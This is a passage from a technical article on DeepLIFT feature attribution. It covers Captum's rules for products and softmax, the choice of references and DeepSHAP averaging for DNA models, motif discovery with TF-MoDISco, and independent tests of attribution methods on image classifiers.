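and the contribution of b follows in the same way. This is the Shapley value for two players. For multiplication it reduces to the preprint's rule, and a comment in the code says that SHAP's DeepExplainer uses the same split. A matrix product is a collection of sums of products, so each matrix gets the average of the other's actual and reference values as its multiplier.

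Scores can jump when a factor changes by less than Captum's limit eps, because the code then uses the ordinary derivative, as it does for a ReLU. For a product, though, the ratio approaches the average of the other factor's two values. For example, for (a − b) × v with a reference of zeros, b = 1 and v = 2, the score of a is 1.01 at a = 1.01. At a = 1, the first factor equals its reference value of 0, and the score of a jumps to 2. The score of b moves from −1 to −2, so the sum is still correct. The rule for matrix products takes the average directly and doesn't have this problem.

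The code also has to distinguish changing quantities from fixed weights. It checks only whether both tensors track gradients and have first dimensions of the same even size. A trainable weight matrix would pass this test if its number of rows equaled the doubled batch size, and the code would then treat half of the weights as reference values. Running the same inputs in batches of another size would reveal the mistake.

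The new rules make scores depend on how a programmer writes a function. These are Captum's results for inputs of 3 and 1 with a reference of (0, 0), calculated from the formulas in its source:

| How the code computes the function | Score of the first input (3) | Score of the second input (1) |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in minimum of two tensors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The same minimum as a − ReLU(a − b) | 0 | 1 |
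| Built-in maximum of two tensors | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| The same maximum, taken along one stacked tensor | 3 | 0 |

The first row matches RevealCancel, although Captum offers only the Rescale rule. Sundararajan and colleagues objected that equivalent networks can get different scores, so their objection applies even to two equivalent lines of code in the same program.

It is unclear when Captum added these rules. Its website had the new source code by mid-June 2026. The release list in piwheels' *captum* dates version 0.8.0 to March 27, 2025 and 0.9.0 to April 17, 2026. The description of 0.9.0 in PyPI's *Model Interpretability for PyTorch* doesn't mention the rules, and Captum's *Algorithm Comparison Matrix* still says that the library overrides gradients "only for a small set of non-linearities". Users can check whether their copy has the rules by searching deep_lift.py for the class _DeepLiftTensorBinaryOp.

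### What the new rules still miss

Captum can't access the sigmoid and tanh functions inside PyTorch's built-in LSTM, so its documentation tells users to build their own LSTM from separate operations.

Captum has a similar gap for transformers. Its list omits PyTorch's scaled_dot_product_attention, a single function that performs both matrix products and the softmax. It also omits the built-in layer_norm, which rescales a layer's activations to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Captum uses ordinary derivatives for both functions.

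Using the derivative to score layer_norm's inputs can bring back saturation. With two units, layer_norm turns (3, −3), or any other pair whose first number is clearly larger, into (1, −1), ignoring a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the reference pair is (0, 0), the first output rises from 0 to 1, but its derivative at (3, −3) is 0, so both inputs get a score of 0. If a programmer writes the normalization out as separate steps, the software applies DeepLIFT's rules to them.

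### Two rules for softmax

Each output of a softmax depends on all of its logits, so a rule has to divide the credit among them. For a softmax module, Captum treats each output as a function of its own logit alone and divides the change in the output by the change in that logit. For a direct call to the softmax function, it instead handles four steps separately: subtracting the largest logit to prevent overflow, taking exponentials, adding them up and dividing.

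Suppose two logits go from (0, 0) to (1.79, 0.69), which raises the first attention weight from 0.5 to 0.75. The first logit pushed this weight up, and the second pulled it down by a smaller amount. A calculation with Captum's formulas gives:

| Method | Score of the first logit | Score of the second logit | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax module | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Softmax function | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
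| The function's steps without the subtraction | 0.47 | −0.22 | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.41 | −0.16 | 0.25 |
| Shapley value | 0.39 | −0.14 | 0.25 |

The module's rule ignores the second logit. The function's rule is worse, because it gives all the credit to the logit that worked against the change. This happens because the subtraction makes the largest logit 0, which was also its value on the reference, so the rule treats it as unchanged and gives it a multiplier of 0. Without the subtraction, both logits get the right sign.

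Both of Captum's rules can also produce very large multipliers. If the first logit rises by 0.001 while the second rises by 2, the first weight falls by 0.38. The module's rule then gives the first logit a multiplier of about −381. Passing such numbers through many layers can magnify rounding errors.

### Checking that the scores add up

Captum can return a convergence delta, which is the sum of the scores minus the actual change in the output. For the product at the start of this section, ordinary derivatives would give a delta of 8 − 4 = 4. In a small ReLU network described on PyPI, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients give the same scores, with a delta of 0 for DeepLIFT and below one millionth for integrated gradients.

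tangermeme's *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations*, a tutorial for a package that analyzes DNA models, shows the check finding a real error. The model is BPNet, which predicts how strongly a protein binds along a stretch of DNA. To get one number to explain, the tutorial multiplies each output logit by its softmax probability and adds up the products. With this step handled as if it were linear, the deltas for 20 references ranged from 0.66 to 1.40. Once the tutorial registered the multiplication as nonlinear, they fell to about one ten-millionth.

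Scores can have the correct sum and still be split incorrectly among the inputs. The registered rule assigns the whole change in each product to its own logit, although the probability also depends on all the other logits. The two softmax rules above also both give the correct sum, but their scores are very different.

A large delta can also be a false alarm. When the tutorial passed Captum a DNA-specific correction for the scores, the deltas rose to between 2.3 and 3.8 in size, because Captum applies the correction before it checks the sum. The attributions still matched tangermeme's, and the deltas were close to 0 without the correction. Users should therefore check the raw scores for each reference, before any correction or averaging.

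Lightrun's *Large DeepLift delta with BERT explicit softmax init*, a copy of a bug report discussed in December 2020, shows how far the scores can be from adding up in a transformer. A Captum user was trying to explain BERT, a language model from Google, and first got a delta of −1.9. After the user turned the softmax into a module so that Captum would apply its rule, the delta became about −12 million. A Captum developer then found, in a small example, that the scores added up only with the plain ratio of changes, which is the rule the 2026 source uses for softmax modules. With a single hidden layer and a different normalization, the user reduced the delta to −8.5, but it grew again with three layers.

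This exchange predates Captum's rules for matrix products, so it is weak evidence of how the current code would do on BERT. The user had also found the original scores misleading when compared with integrated gradients, although their delta was only −1.9.

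## DNA sequences: choosing references, averaging over them and finding motifs

DeepLIFT's scores explain an output only by comparison with a reference, even when they add up exactly. A different reference can give very different scores. Shrikumar and colleagues advise users to ask what they want to measure differences against.

Chen and colleagues show how much the choice of reference matters, using a network that predicts from US health survey data whether a person will die within 15 years. They explained its prediction for a 74-year-old man twice. When the references were participants of all ages, his age and sex stood out. When they were other older men, his sex had no effect, his age mattered less and his physical activity mattered much more, because older people are less active than the population as a whole. The prediction was the same both times, but the first scores explain why his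 risk differs from most people's, and the second why it differs from that of other older men.

They clustered the participants by age and sex and took each person's references from the nearest cluster. They then masked features in order of importance. For older men, these references did much better than references from the general population. But the test replaced each masked feature with its average among older men, so it favored scores that compare a man with his peers.

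### Black and blurred images

The supplement to the DeepLIFT paper compares two references on a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs. Shrikumar described the results in 2018 in *Queries on implementing DeepLIFT*, a thread on the users' forum. The outlines of objects stand out when the reference is a blurred copy of the photograph. The scores are more confusing with a black image, possibly because they also reflect color. Shrikumar generally advises choosing a reference that keeps the properties the user doesn't care about and scrambles the ones they do care about.

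A blurred copy of a photograph keeps the broad areas of color but loses the fine detail. Using it as the reference makes the heat map easier to read, but flat areas score close to zero even if the network relies on their color, because the photograph and the copy hardly differ there. Outlines in the heat map are therefore weak evidence that the network recognizes objects by their shape.

A black reference has the opposite problem, since black pixels can't get a score, as in the erasure experiment. Chen and colleagues compared it with using 1,000 random training images as references on a CIFAR-10 network with 75.56% accuracy. With the black reference, dark regions got small scores even where they seemed important, and averaging the scores over the 1,000 images corrected this. They also used a set of reference images to explain a classifier of handwritten zeros, and this helped there too, as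 the empty center of the 0 counted toward classifying it as a zero.

### Zeros, frequencies and shuffled copies

DNA has no blank letter. The four numbers that a network reads at each position form a one-hot code, in which A is (1, 0, 0, 0), C is (0, 1, 0, 0), G is (0, 0, 1, 0) and T is (0, 0, 0, 1). Suppose a filter in the first layer has weights of 6, 2, 4 and 4 for the four letters at one position, and the sequence has an A there. By the Linear rule, the position's score for the filter is 6 minus the amount that the reference contributes:

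| Reference at this position | Contribution of the reference | Score of the A |
|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 0 | 6 |
| All zeros, after centring the weights | 4 | 2 |
| Letter frequencies (0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3) | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| A shuffled copy with a C here | 2 | 4 |
| A shuffled copy with an A here | 6 | 0 |
| Average over many shuffled copies | 4.2 | 1.8 |

With an all-zero reference, the A gets 6, but any other letter would also get a positive score. Most of the 6 is credit for having any letter there at all. In their 2016 preprint, Shrikumar and colleagues remove this credit by centring the weights. They subtract the mean, here 4, from each weight and add it to the filter's bias, which leaves weights of 2, −2, 0 and 0. The filter's output on a real sequence doesn't change, because exactly one of the four inputs at each position is 1. On an all-zero input, however, the filter's pre-activation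 is now its average over the four letters. An all-zero reference with centred weights is therefore equivalent to a reference of 0.25 for every letter with the original weights.

Centring doesn't change a position's total score if the reference's four numbers add up to 1, as base frequencies and one-hot encoded letters do, because the amount it subtracts then cancels out.

Shrikumar and colleagues used the centred all-zero reference in their first DNA experiment. They trained a network to distinguish 200-letter sequences containing both GATA and CAGATG from those containing only one. In the sequence they show, DeepLIFT picked out both patterns, while gradient×input missed GATA. In 2017 they switched to using letter frequencies or shuffled copies of the sequence as the reference, and reported sensible results with either.

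In the table, frequencies and the average over shuffled copies give the same score, because a filter's pre-activation is only a weighted sum. They can differ after a ReLU. Take a unit that detects the pair CG:

ReLU(c + g − 1)

Here c is the C number at one position and g is the G number at the next. On the frequency reference, the unit computes ReLU(0.2 + 0.2 − 1) = 0 at every position. A random sequence of 2,000 letters with the same frequencies would contain about 80 CG pairs. A network that counted these pairs would output 0 on the reference and about 80 on the random sequence, and DeepLIFT would have to divide that whole difference among the inputs.

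Shuffled copies avoid this because they are possible sequences. Biologists usually shuffle DNA so that every pair of neighboring letters occurs as often as before. For example, ACGATA and ATACGA both contain the pairs AC, CG, GA, AT and TA, but only ACGATA contains the GATA motif. According to tangermeme's *Tutorial A3*, keeping the pairs matters because of methylation, a chemical mark that cells attach to CG pairs.

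If a 2,000-letter region has 150 CG pairs, each of these shuffled copies has 150 too. The pair-counting network then gives the same output for the region and each copy, so the scores add up to 0. The heat map would still highlight the CG pairs. Averaged over many copies, each pair would score about 0.9, offset by small negative scores spread over the rest of the sequence.

### How many shuffled copies

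The tutorial tests how many shuffles to use as references for Beluga, a network that predicts protein binding and DNA accessibility from 2,000 letters of sequence. It inserts two AP-1 motifs into a random sequence and scores it with 1, 2, 5, 20 and 50 shuffles. With more shuffles, the scores of the two motifs become more alike, and each additional shuffle changes the scores less.

With a single shuffle, several letters inside one of the motifs scored exactly zero because the reference happened to have the same letter in the same place. In a sequence with equal letter frequencies, this happens at about one position in four, so two or three letters of a ten-letter motif score zero. Averaging over several shuffles fills these gaps but does not remove the effect completely, because a letter that makes up 40% of a sequence still matches its reference about 40% of the time and scores zero in those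 comparisons.

A user who compares the scores for two outputs needs the same shuffles for both. Otherwise, random differences between the references can look like differences between the outputs. A user can also shuffle only part of a sequence to study one motif in its real surroundings. The letters outside that part then score zero by construction, even if the network relies on them.

Nobody has shown which reference is best, partly because, according to the tutorial, there is no clear way to evaluate references. The DeepLIFT code's notes, as copied on Ecosyste.ms, still describe the choice as an open problem. They suggest at least running the network on the reference to see whether the output is what the user expects. This is easy to check for DNA, where a shuffled copy that still gets a high prediction is a poor substitute for inactive DNA.

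### DeepSHAP

DeepSHAP is the usual name for averaging DeepLIFT's scores over a set of references. With K references r₁, r₂, …, the score of feature i is

φᵢ = (1/K) × Σₖ Cᵢ(x, rₖ)

where Cᵢ(x, rₖ) is the contribution score of feature i on input x with reference rₖ. For each reference the scores add up to F(x) − F(rₖ). Their averages therefore add up to the output minus the mean output on the references.

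The saturated network from the section on the Rescale rule, whose output rises with i₁ + i₂ and levels off at 1, shows what the average means. The input is (1, 1):

| Reference | Output on the reference | Score of i₁ | Score of i₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of the two rows above | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| The single reference (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.5 |

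The output is the same as at (1, 0), so there is no credit to divide. Each average of 0.25 combines a comparison in which the input got half the credit with one in which it got none. A user who sees only the averages can't distinguish this network from one in which each input contributes 0.25 in every comparison.

The last row is DeepSHAP as Lundberg and Lee first defined it in 2017, which uses the average of the data as a single reference instead of averaging scores. Here the two versions give the same total but split it differently. The difference can be larger. For the references (0, 0) and (2, 0), averaging the scores gives each input 0.25, while using their average, (1, 0), as the reference gives each input 0. Chen and colleagues, including Lundberg and Lee, corrected the definition in 2019.

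### Why it approximates Shapley values

Lundberg and Lee wanted fast estimates of what they call SHAP values. These are Shapley values where the output for an incomplete set of features is the expected output given only those features. They reach DeepLIFT by assuming, for simplicity, that the features are independent and the model is linear. Independence lets them draw values for the missing features from the data without regard to the known ones. Linearity means that running the model once on the average of those values gives the same result as running it on each and averaging the outputs. Their earlier paper, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), describes DeepLIFT's scores as the exact values for a linearized version of the network.

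Lundberg and Lee tested whether people divide credit in a similar way. They told volunteers about three men who together won $5, one dollar for each question the best of them answered correctly. The men had answered five, four and none. The Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0, since the second man would have won $4 without the first. The volunteers' answers agreed much better with the SHAP values than with those of DeepLIFT or LIME. This supports the Shapley value as an account of how people assign credit fairly, but it is little evidence of how well DeepSHAP approximates that value in a large network.

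Averaging over references gives the output with some features missing without assuming that the model is linear at that step. Chen and colleagues prove that one can then calculate Shapley values for each reference separately and average them. This works because a Shapley value is itself an average over the orders in which features are switched, and the two averages can be taken in either order.

The remaining assumption is that features from the input and a reference can be mixed freely, even where the mixture would be impossible in real data. DeepLIFT also only approximates the Shapley values for each reference. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022), a review, describes DeepLIFT's results as biased because of the chain rule and the approximations at each layer. Adding references makes the average steadier but doesn't remove this bias. The review reports that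 Deep Approximate Shapley Propagation, which Ancona, Öztireli and Gross proposed in 2019, had a lower bias in tests. But it needs many more runs of the network, and its original version requires an all-zero reference, so shuffled DNA can't be used as the reference.

### Chains of different models

Chen and colleagues later extended DeepSHAP with a generalized rescale rule, which handles chains where one model's output is another's input, even if the models are of different kinds. For example, a bank may use a credit score from another company as an input to its own decision model. Suppose an applicant's credit score is 650, the reference applicant's is 600, and the difference contributes 0.1 to the bank model's output. If the credit company attributes 30 of the 50 extra points to a long payment record and 20 to low debt, the payment record contributes 0.1 × 30/50 = 0.06 to the bank model's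 output and the low debt contributes 0.04. Each model can use any method whose scores add up to the difference between its output and the reference output, such as DeepLIFT for a neural network and TreeSHAP for decision trees.

The companies don't have to show each other their models, but they have to use the same references. In a simulated chain of a fraud model, a credit model and a bank model, explaining the bank's model alone showed only that the fraud and credit scores mattered. Explaining the full chain identified the features that influenced those scores, such as the age of the applicant's oldest account and the time since the last late payment. When Chen and colleagues masked the most important features, DeepSHAP's attributions for the chain were competitive with those of the best methods that need access to every model, and DeepSHAP was several orders of magnitude faster.

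If the applicant and the reference have the same credit score, the rule sets the resulting 0/0 to 0. A long payment record and a high debt that cancelled each other out would then both receive zero attribution. DeepLIFT avoids this problem within a network because its multipliers would carry the two opposite contributions further back. The extended method also lacks implementation invariance. Chen and colleagues recommend it mainly for debugging and finding scientific leads, and suggest exact methods or simpler models for high-stakes decisions where feasible.

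### From measurements to motifs

Biologists have used these scores, for example in *ChromBPNet* (Pampari, Shcherbina and colleagues, 2025), to study which DNA letters make a stretch of the genome accessible to proteins. One way to measure accessibility is ATAC-seq, in which researchers count the insertions that an enzyme called Tn5 makes at each position in open DNA. In DNase-seq, they count the cuts made by a different enzyme.

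The network is based on BPNet, a convolutional network that predicts where individual proteins bind, but has 512 filters per layer instead of 64. It reads 2,114 letters of DNA and predicts the total number of insertions in the middle 1,000 positions and their distribution, or profile. In a line of human leukemia cells, predicted and measured totals had a correlation of 0.70 on chromosomes left out of training.

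Pampari and colleagues then used DeepLIFT/DeepSHAP to score every letter in 30,000 accessible regions, once for the total and once for the profile. This gave them far too many scores to inspect by eye, so they passed them to TF-MoDISco, a program that looks for recurring patterns:

1. It picks out short stretches with high scores, called seqlets.
2. It aligns the seqlets from all regions and groups similar ones together.
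3. It merges each group into one motif, which it describes by how often each letter occurs at each position and by the letters' average contribution scores.

Unlike letter counts, the average scores, called a contribution weight matrix, show how much each letter in a motif contributes to the prediction. A letter may occur in nearly every copy of the motif but have an average contribution close to zero because it doesn't affect the prediction.

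The scores for the total yielded motifs of proteins known to open DNA in these cells, including GATA–TAL, CTCF and SP1. Many motifs from the profile scores matched no known protein, and the most prominent of these resembled the sequences that Tn5 prefers. The network had learned the measuring enzyme's sequence preferences along with the biology. Its accuracy alone would not have revealed this, because those preferences help to predict the measurements.

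To separate the enzyme's influence from that of the regulatory sequence, ChromBPNet uses a small second network, which the researchers trained on background DNA where no proteins were bound. In accessible regions, this network predicted the shape of the profile well but not the total, for which its predictions had a correlation of −0.16 with the measurements. The researchers ran DeepLIFT and TF-MoDISco on it to check that it had learned the enzyme's preferences and no protein motifs.

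### Scores for letters that are absent

TF-MoDISco can also use hypothetical scores, which estimate what each of the four letters would contribute if it stood at a given position. They take little extra work, because the backward pass already produces a multiplier for all four numbers. With a single reference sequence, the hypothetical score of letter b is

m(b) − m(reference letter)

Suppose that at one position the multipliers for A, C, G and T are 0.1, 0, 0.5 and −0.1, and the sequence has a G where the reference has an A. The G's actual score is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. The hypothetical scores are 0 for A, −0.1 for C and −0.2 for T. If there are several references, the user averages the scores over them.

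*Neural network modeling of differential binding between wild-type and mutant CTCF* (2022) describes a hypothetical score as the extent to which the network is "expecting" a letter. This helps when motifs vary, because two copies that differ in one letter will still have similar hypothetical scores if the network favors the same letter there. The study ran TF-MoDISco on both kinds of score to find which letters certain parts of the protein CTCF tend to bind. The reference for these scores was a row of Ns, the symbol for an unknown letter.

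Hypothetical scores are estimates because the multipliers are computed on the original sequence. Replacing a letter can switch units on or off, which changes the multipliers. For an important letter, it is safer to run the network on the altered sequence.

*Multiomics and deep learning dissect regulatory syntax in human development* (2026), which worked with ChromBPNet models for 189 cell types, used the scores to erase motifs from 1,000 sequences in one type of heart cell. At each position, the researchers put in the letter whose hypothetical score was closest to zero. To the extent that the estimates are right, this is less likely than using random letters to create a new motif by accident.

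### How the motifs compare with experiments

The broadest check comes from *JASPAR 2026*, the latest release of a public motif database. Its curators trained a BPNet model on each of many human protein-binding datasets, ran DeepLIFT and TF-MoDISco on every model, and kept only motifs supported by separate experiments outside living cells. This left 353 motifs for 240 proteins. The separate experiments make it unlikely that these motifs are artifacts of the networks or the scores. However, these counts don't give a success rate, because they include only the proteins that passed.

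*Deciphering regulatory DNA sequences and noncoding genetic variants using neural network models* (2019) applies DeepLIFT to a network that predicts the results of a reporter assay, an experiment that measures how strongly thousands of short pieces of DNA activate a gene. It compares DeepLIFT's scores with Sharpr scores, which the original experimenters had calculated for each letter from the same data. Of about 328,000 places that matched a known motif, 51,730 were significant according to at least one method and 10,556 according to both. That overlap is about four times what would be expected by chance, and the two scores had a correlation of 0.43 over all the places. Since both methods used the same measurements, errors in the data could account for some of the agreement. The comparison also doesn't show which method was right in the many places where they disagreed.

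Other studies have compared their results with known motifs. *Cooperativity enables widespread role of low-affinity motifs in chromatin accessibility* (2026) trained BPNet on the binding of five proteins in 154,827 regions of the mouse genome. *Widespread low-affinity motifs enhance chromatin accessibility and regulatory potential in mESCs* (2025) reports that a BPNet model for the same five proteins recovered all the expected motifs, while a ChromBPNet model of accessibility recovered all except the Nanog motif. A motif can therefore be important for binding but missing from the explanation of an accessibility model.

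Researchers also use the motifs to decide what to measure next. *Interpreting regulatory mechanisms of Hippo signaling through a deep learning sequence model* (2025) trained BPNet on five proteins and used DeepLIFT and TF-MoDISco to find their motifs. The team confirmed the motifs by hand against known ones and the measured binding, mapped them across the genome, and chose regions with particular pairs of motifs to measure enhancer activity. In such a study, the scores only help narrow down what to measure, and the later measurements can reveal errors in them.

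### Mutating every letter instead

The main alternative to DeepLIFT for DNA is in-silico mutagenesis. According to tangermeme, it takes three runs of the network per letter, one for each possible replacement, or 6,342 for a ChromBPNet input. Thirty thousand regions would take about 190 million runs. DeepLIFT with 20 shuffled references would need 600,000 comparisons for the same regions, each with a forward pass for the sequence and the reference and one backward pass.

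Mutagenesis takes more computation, but it gives the true effect of each individual change on the network's output, without a rule for dividing credit. However, it can miss motifs when one compensates for the loss of another, and it tended to rank second to DeepLIFT in the realistic simulations by Prakash and colleagues. Two runs of the network are enough to find the effect of one genetic variant, so there is no reason to use DeepLIFT for that. DeepLIFT is more useful for scanning long sequences when nobody knows in advance which letters matter.

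*Tangermeme* (Schreiber, 2026) describes a library that offers both methods for almost any DNA model. Most DeepLIFT/SHAP programs must hold all of a sequence's references in memory at once, which is difficult with very large models, but tangermeme can process them one at a time. Schreiber also found that other programs can give wrong scores without warning if a model uses the same activation module more than once. Tangermeme warns the user when the scores don't sum to the difference between the model's outputs for the sequence and the reference.

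The library has its own method for finding seqlets. It accepts a stretch if its total score is higher than random draws from all the scores would be likely to produce, and if every shorter stretch inside it, down to four letters by default, also meets this test. To compare this with TF-MoDISco's method, Schreiber put the MYC motif CACGTG into the middle of 100 random sequences of 2,114 letters. Both methods marked more than the planted motif, and TF-MoDISco marked much more of each sequence than the library's method did. Some of the extra marks may have been correct, since this six-letter motif occurs by chance about once in every two sequences of that length. TF-MoDISco also marks seqlets broadly by design, because its later steps split or discard them.

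Schreiber then used the scores to compare two networks that both predict where MYC binds. BPNet relied almost entirely on the MYC motif, while Beluga responded to many motifs, including ones associated with open DNA and the start of transcription. Beluga's scores could mean that MYC needs these other motifs to bind, or that Beluga has learned to recognize the kind of region where MYC is usually found. An experiment would be needed to tell which network is closer to what happens in a cell, because attributions can only show that the networks work differently.

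In DNA research, newer programs have largely replaced the original DeepLIFT code, which last changed in April 2022 according to Ecosyste.ms. The Hippo study used the Kundaje Lab's adaptation of DeepExplain, and the atlas of human development used tangermeme for its motif experiments. Neither program implements RevealCancel.

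## Removed features and randomised weights: independent tests of the scores

For networks trained on DNA, researchers can compare DeepLIFT's scores with known motifs. Most other networks have no comparable reference, so researchers have to test the scores using the network itself. One kind of test removes features and checks whether the output changes as their scores predict. Another replaces the network's weights with random numbers and checks whether the scores change. Independent researchers have run both kinds, mostly on image classifiers.

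### Removing random groups of features

Ancona and colleagues tested how well the Rescale rule meets Sensitivity-n, their requirement from the first section that the scores of any n features add up to the change in the output when all n are set to zero. When n is the total number of features, this is summation-to-delta with a reference of zeros. When n is 1, a simple method called occlusion always meets the requirement, because it sets one feature at a time to zero and uses the change in the output as that feature's score.

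As the first section explained, no method can pass Sensitivity-n for every n when features interact. For example, in the saturated network at (1, 1), Sensitivity-1 requires scores of 0 and 0, while Sensitivity-2 requires scores that add up to 1. Occlusion gives 0 and 0, so it passes only Sensitivity-1, while Rescale gives ½ and ½ and passes only Sensitivity-2.

Ancona and colleagues go slightly too far when they say in their proof that every nonlinear model contains a pair of features like this. The function ReLU(x₁ − 1) + ReLU(x₂ − 1) is nonlinear, but occlusion, integrated gradients and Rescale all pass both tests on it because its inputs don't interact.

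Since every method had to fail somewhere, Ancona and colleagues measured how closely each one came. For each input they drew 100 random groups of each size they tested, from a single feature up to about 80% of them. They then calculated the correlation between the groups' total scores and the actual changes in the output, and averaged it over about 1,000 inputs per dataset. The networks were:

- a perceptron and a convolutional network for MNIST digits, each with four different nonlinear functions
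- a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10 photographs
- Inception V3, a much larger image classifier, on 1,000 photographs like those in ImageNet, a standard collection
- a perceptron and an LSTM that judge whether film reviews are positive.

Rescale and integrated gradients gave very similar results on most of these networks, and Ancona and colleagues recommend Rescale as a good, faster approximation of integrated gradients. The exception was the LSTM, where their version of DeepLIFT had no rule for products. Without that rule, it must have divided the credit in the wrong proportions as well as double counting it, because making all the scores for an input too large by the same factor would not have lowered the correlation.

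All the methods gave the same results on the film-review perceptron, with a nearly perfect correlation for almost every group size. This network treats each word almost independently of the others, so it can't show which method handles interactions best.

The hardest case was Inception V3, where all the gradient-based methods, including Rescale, were poor at predicting whether removing pixels would raise or lower the output. Ancona and colleagues attribute the speckled look of the heat maps to this. Occlusion was better at finding the few most important features, but its correlation fell steadily as the groups of removed pixels grew.

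Ancona and colleagues removed a pixel by setting it to zero, which was mid-gray because they had scaled pixel values to run from −1 to 1. On the digits, this changed the black background as well as the white strokes, whereas the erasure test in the DeepLIFT paper could only erase strokes. The two tests therefore measure different things even on the same kind of image.

### Randomizing the weights

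A network's last layer determines which class it predicts, so an explanation of the prediction should depend on that layer's weights. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed replacing the weights with random numbers, starting from the last layer, and comparing the heat maps before and after. The map from guided backpropagation stayed the same when they randomised the last layer.

In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf applied this check to many methods that modify backpropagation, and only DeepLIFT passed. We can see why the others failed by treating each layer's backward step as a matrix that turns the relevance of the layer's outputs into the relevance of its inputs. A deep network multiplies many of these matrices together. In LRP-α₁β₀, the version of layer-wise relevance propagation that uses only positive terms, none of the matrices has negative entries.

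Suppose every layer has two units and uses a matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). An explanation of the first class starts with relevance (1, 0), and an explanation of the second starts with (0, 1):

| Layers passed | First class | Second class | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 0.8 |
| 2 | (5, 4) | (4, 5) | 0.976 |
| 3 | (14, 13) | (13, 14) | 0.997 |

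Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers match, ignoring their overall scale, and equals 1 for a perfect match. After three layers, the two classes have almost the same explanation. Any remaining difference in scale disappears when software rescales the scores to draw a heat map.

This happens because the matrix at each step mixes the earlier results in positive amounts, so the new results always lie between the old ones. Sixt and his co-authors prove that, apart from a few special cases, long products of such matrices end up giving the same direction whatever relevance they start from. In a simulation with random matrices the size of those in VGG-16, an image classifier, the directions matched to within rounding error after seven steps.

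Negative numbers can prevent this, but they don't always. With rows (2, −1) and (1, 2), the two classes get (2, 1) and (−1, 2) after one layer and (3, 4) and (−4, 3) after two, and they stay at right angles however many layers follow. With rows (2, −1) and (−1, 2), they get (5, −4) and (−4, 5) after two layers, so the second explanation is close to the first with its signs reversed. In the experiments, versions of LRP that let some negative relevance through still converged at their usual settings.

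### Why DeepLIFT's scores don't converge

DeepLIFT avoids the problem through its signed Linear rule. For a unit i whose activation rose, the multiplier is

m(i) = Σ (positive weights) × m(j⁺) + Σ (negative weights) × m(j⁻)

where j⁺ and j⁻ are the positive and negative parts of each unit j in the next layer. For a unit whose activation fell, j⁺ and j⁻ trade places. Information about a later unit's negative part can therefore affect the score of a unit that rose, and its sign can change on the way.

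To check that this mixing was responsible, the researchers built a version of DeepLIFT without it, in which positive relevance could pass only through positive weights and negative relevance only through negative weights. The positive chain then contained only nonnegative matrices. The negative chain effectively did too, because the product of two matrices with no positive entries has no negative entries. This version converged, and it was among the fastest methods to do so.

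With the Rescale rule, both parts of a unit have the same multiplier, so the formula becomes an ordinary sum over all the weights, positive and negative. Like the plain gradient, Rescale passes because it never discards the negative weights. The paper describes both Rescale and RevealCancel but doesn't say which one its experiments used.

The researchers made three measurements on 200 images, using a small CIFAR-10 network, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, another standard image classifier:

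- They compared the heat map for the correct class with the map for a random class, using a similarity index that is 1 for identical images. The converging methods scored very close to 1. The others, including DeepLIFT, scored between 0.4 and 0.8.
- They randomized the weights from the last layer backward, and the methods fell into the same two groups.
- They replaced the relevance at a late layer with random numbers and compared the results of different draws. The cosine similarity reached at least 0.99 for the converging methods, though one version of LRP converged less strongly on VGG-16. DeepLIFT and LRP's basic rule did not converge.

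Passing this check rules out only one kind of failure. LRP's basic rule also passed, although in a ReLU network it equals gradient×input and its scores make the same sudden jumps at thresholds. LRP-α₁β₀ failed the check, although it gave the ReLU(x − 10) unit sensible scores with no jump. In a deep network, its scores hardly depend on the class. Small hand-built networks can't reveal that problem because it takes several layers to develop.

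### Small changes to the input

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani and Abid (2017) looked for imperceptible changes to a photograph that alter the explanation but not the predicted label. On both ImageNet and CIFAR-10, they found changes that produced very different heat maps for DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and the other importance methods they tested.

These results come from deliberately chosen changes, so they don't show how much the scores vary under ordinary noise. Some of the variation may also come from the network. Suppose the reference logit is 0, and an invisible change lowers the actual logit from 8 to 3 without changing the label. By summation-to-delta, DeepLIFT's scores must then add up to 3 instead of 8, so it would be wrong for them to stay the same.

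In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) make this criticism of robustness tests in general. In one example, adding random noise between −0.05 and 0.05 to an image's pixels made a network misclassify about half of the noisy copies, and raising the limit to 0.06 increased this to 85%. They propose comparing explanations only between inputs that are close together, belong to the same predicted class and have similar logits. They generate such inputs with a second neural network and measure the average distance between the inputs' explanations.

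This stricter comparison would still detect some of DeepLIFT's instability. In the network that computes the smaller of two inputs, the Rescale scores jump when one input overtakes the other. The inputs and outputs just before and after the jump are almost identical, so the instability comes from the attribution rule.

### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers mostly include DeepLIFT as a baseline for new methods. In *H-Sets*, Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues (2026) propose a way to score groups of interacting pixels and compare it with DeepLIFT on eight combinations of network and dataset. Their main measure, ROAD, removes pixels in order of importance and fills the gaps with noisy estimates, so the altered images look less artificial. The score is the average drop in the network's output for the class it originally predicted. A higher score means the method found pixels the network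 relied on more.

| Images | Network | DeepLIFT | Integrated gradients | H-Sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | VGG16 | 0.431 | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| ImageNet | ResNet101 | 0.224 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| ImageNet | DenseNet121 | 0.425 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | MobileNetV3 | 0.348 | 0.06 | 0.37 |
| CUB | VGG16 | 0.566 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| CUB | ResNet101 | 0.437 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| CUB | DenseNet121 | 0.584 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
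| CUB | MobileNetV3 | 0.448 | 0.56 | 0.60 |

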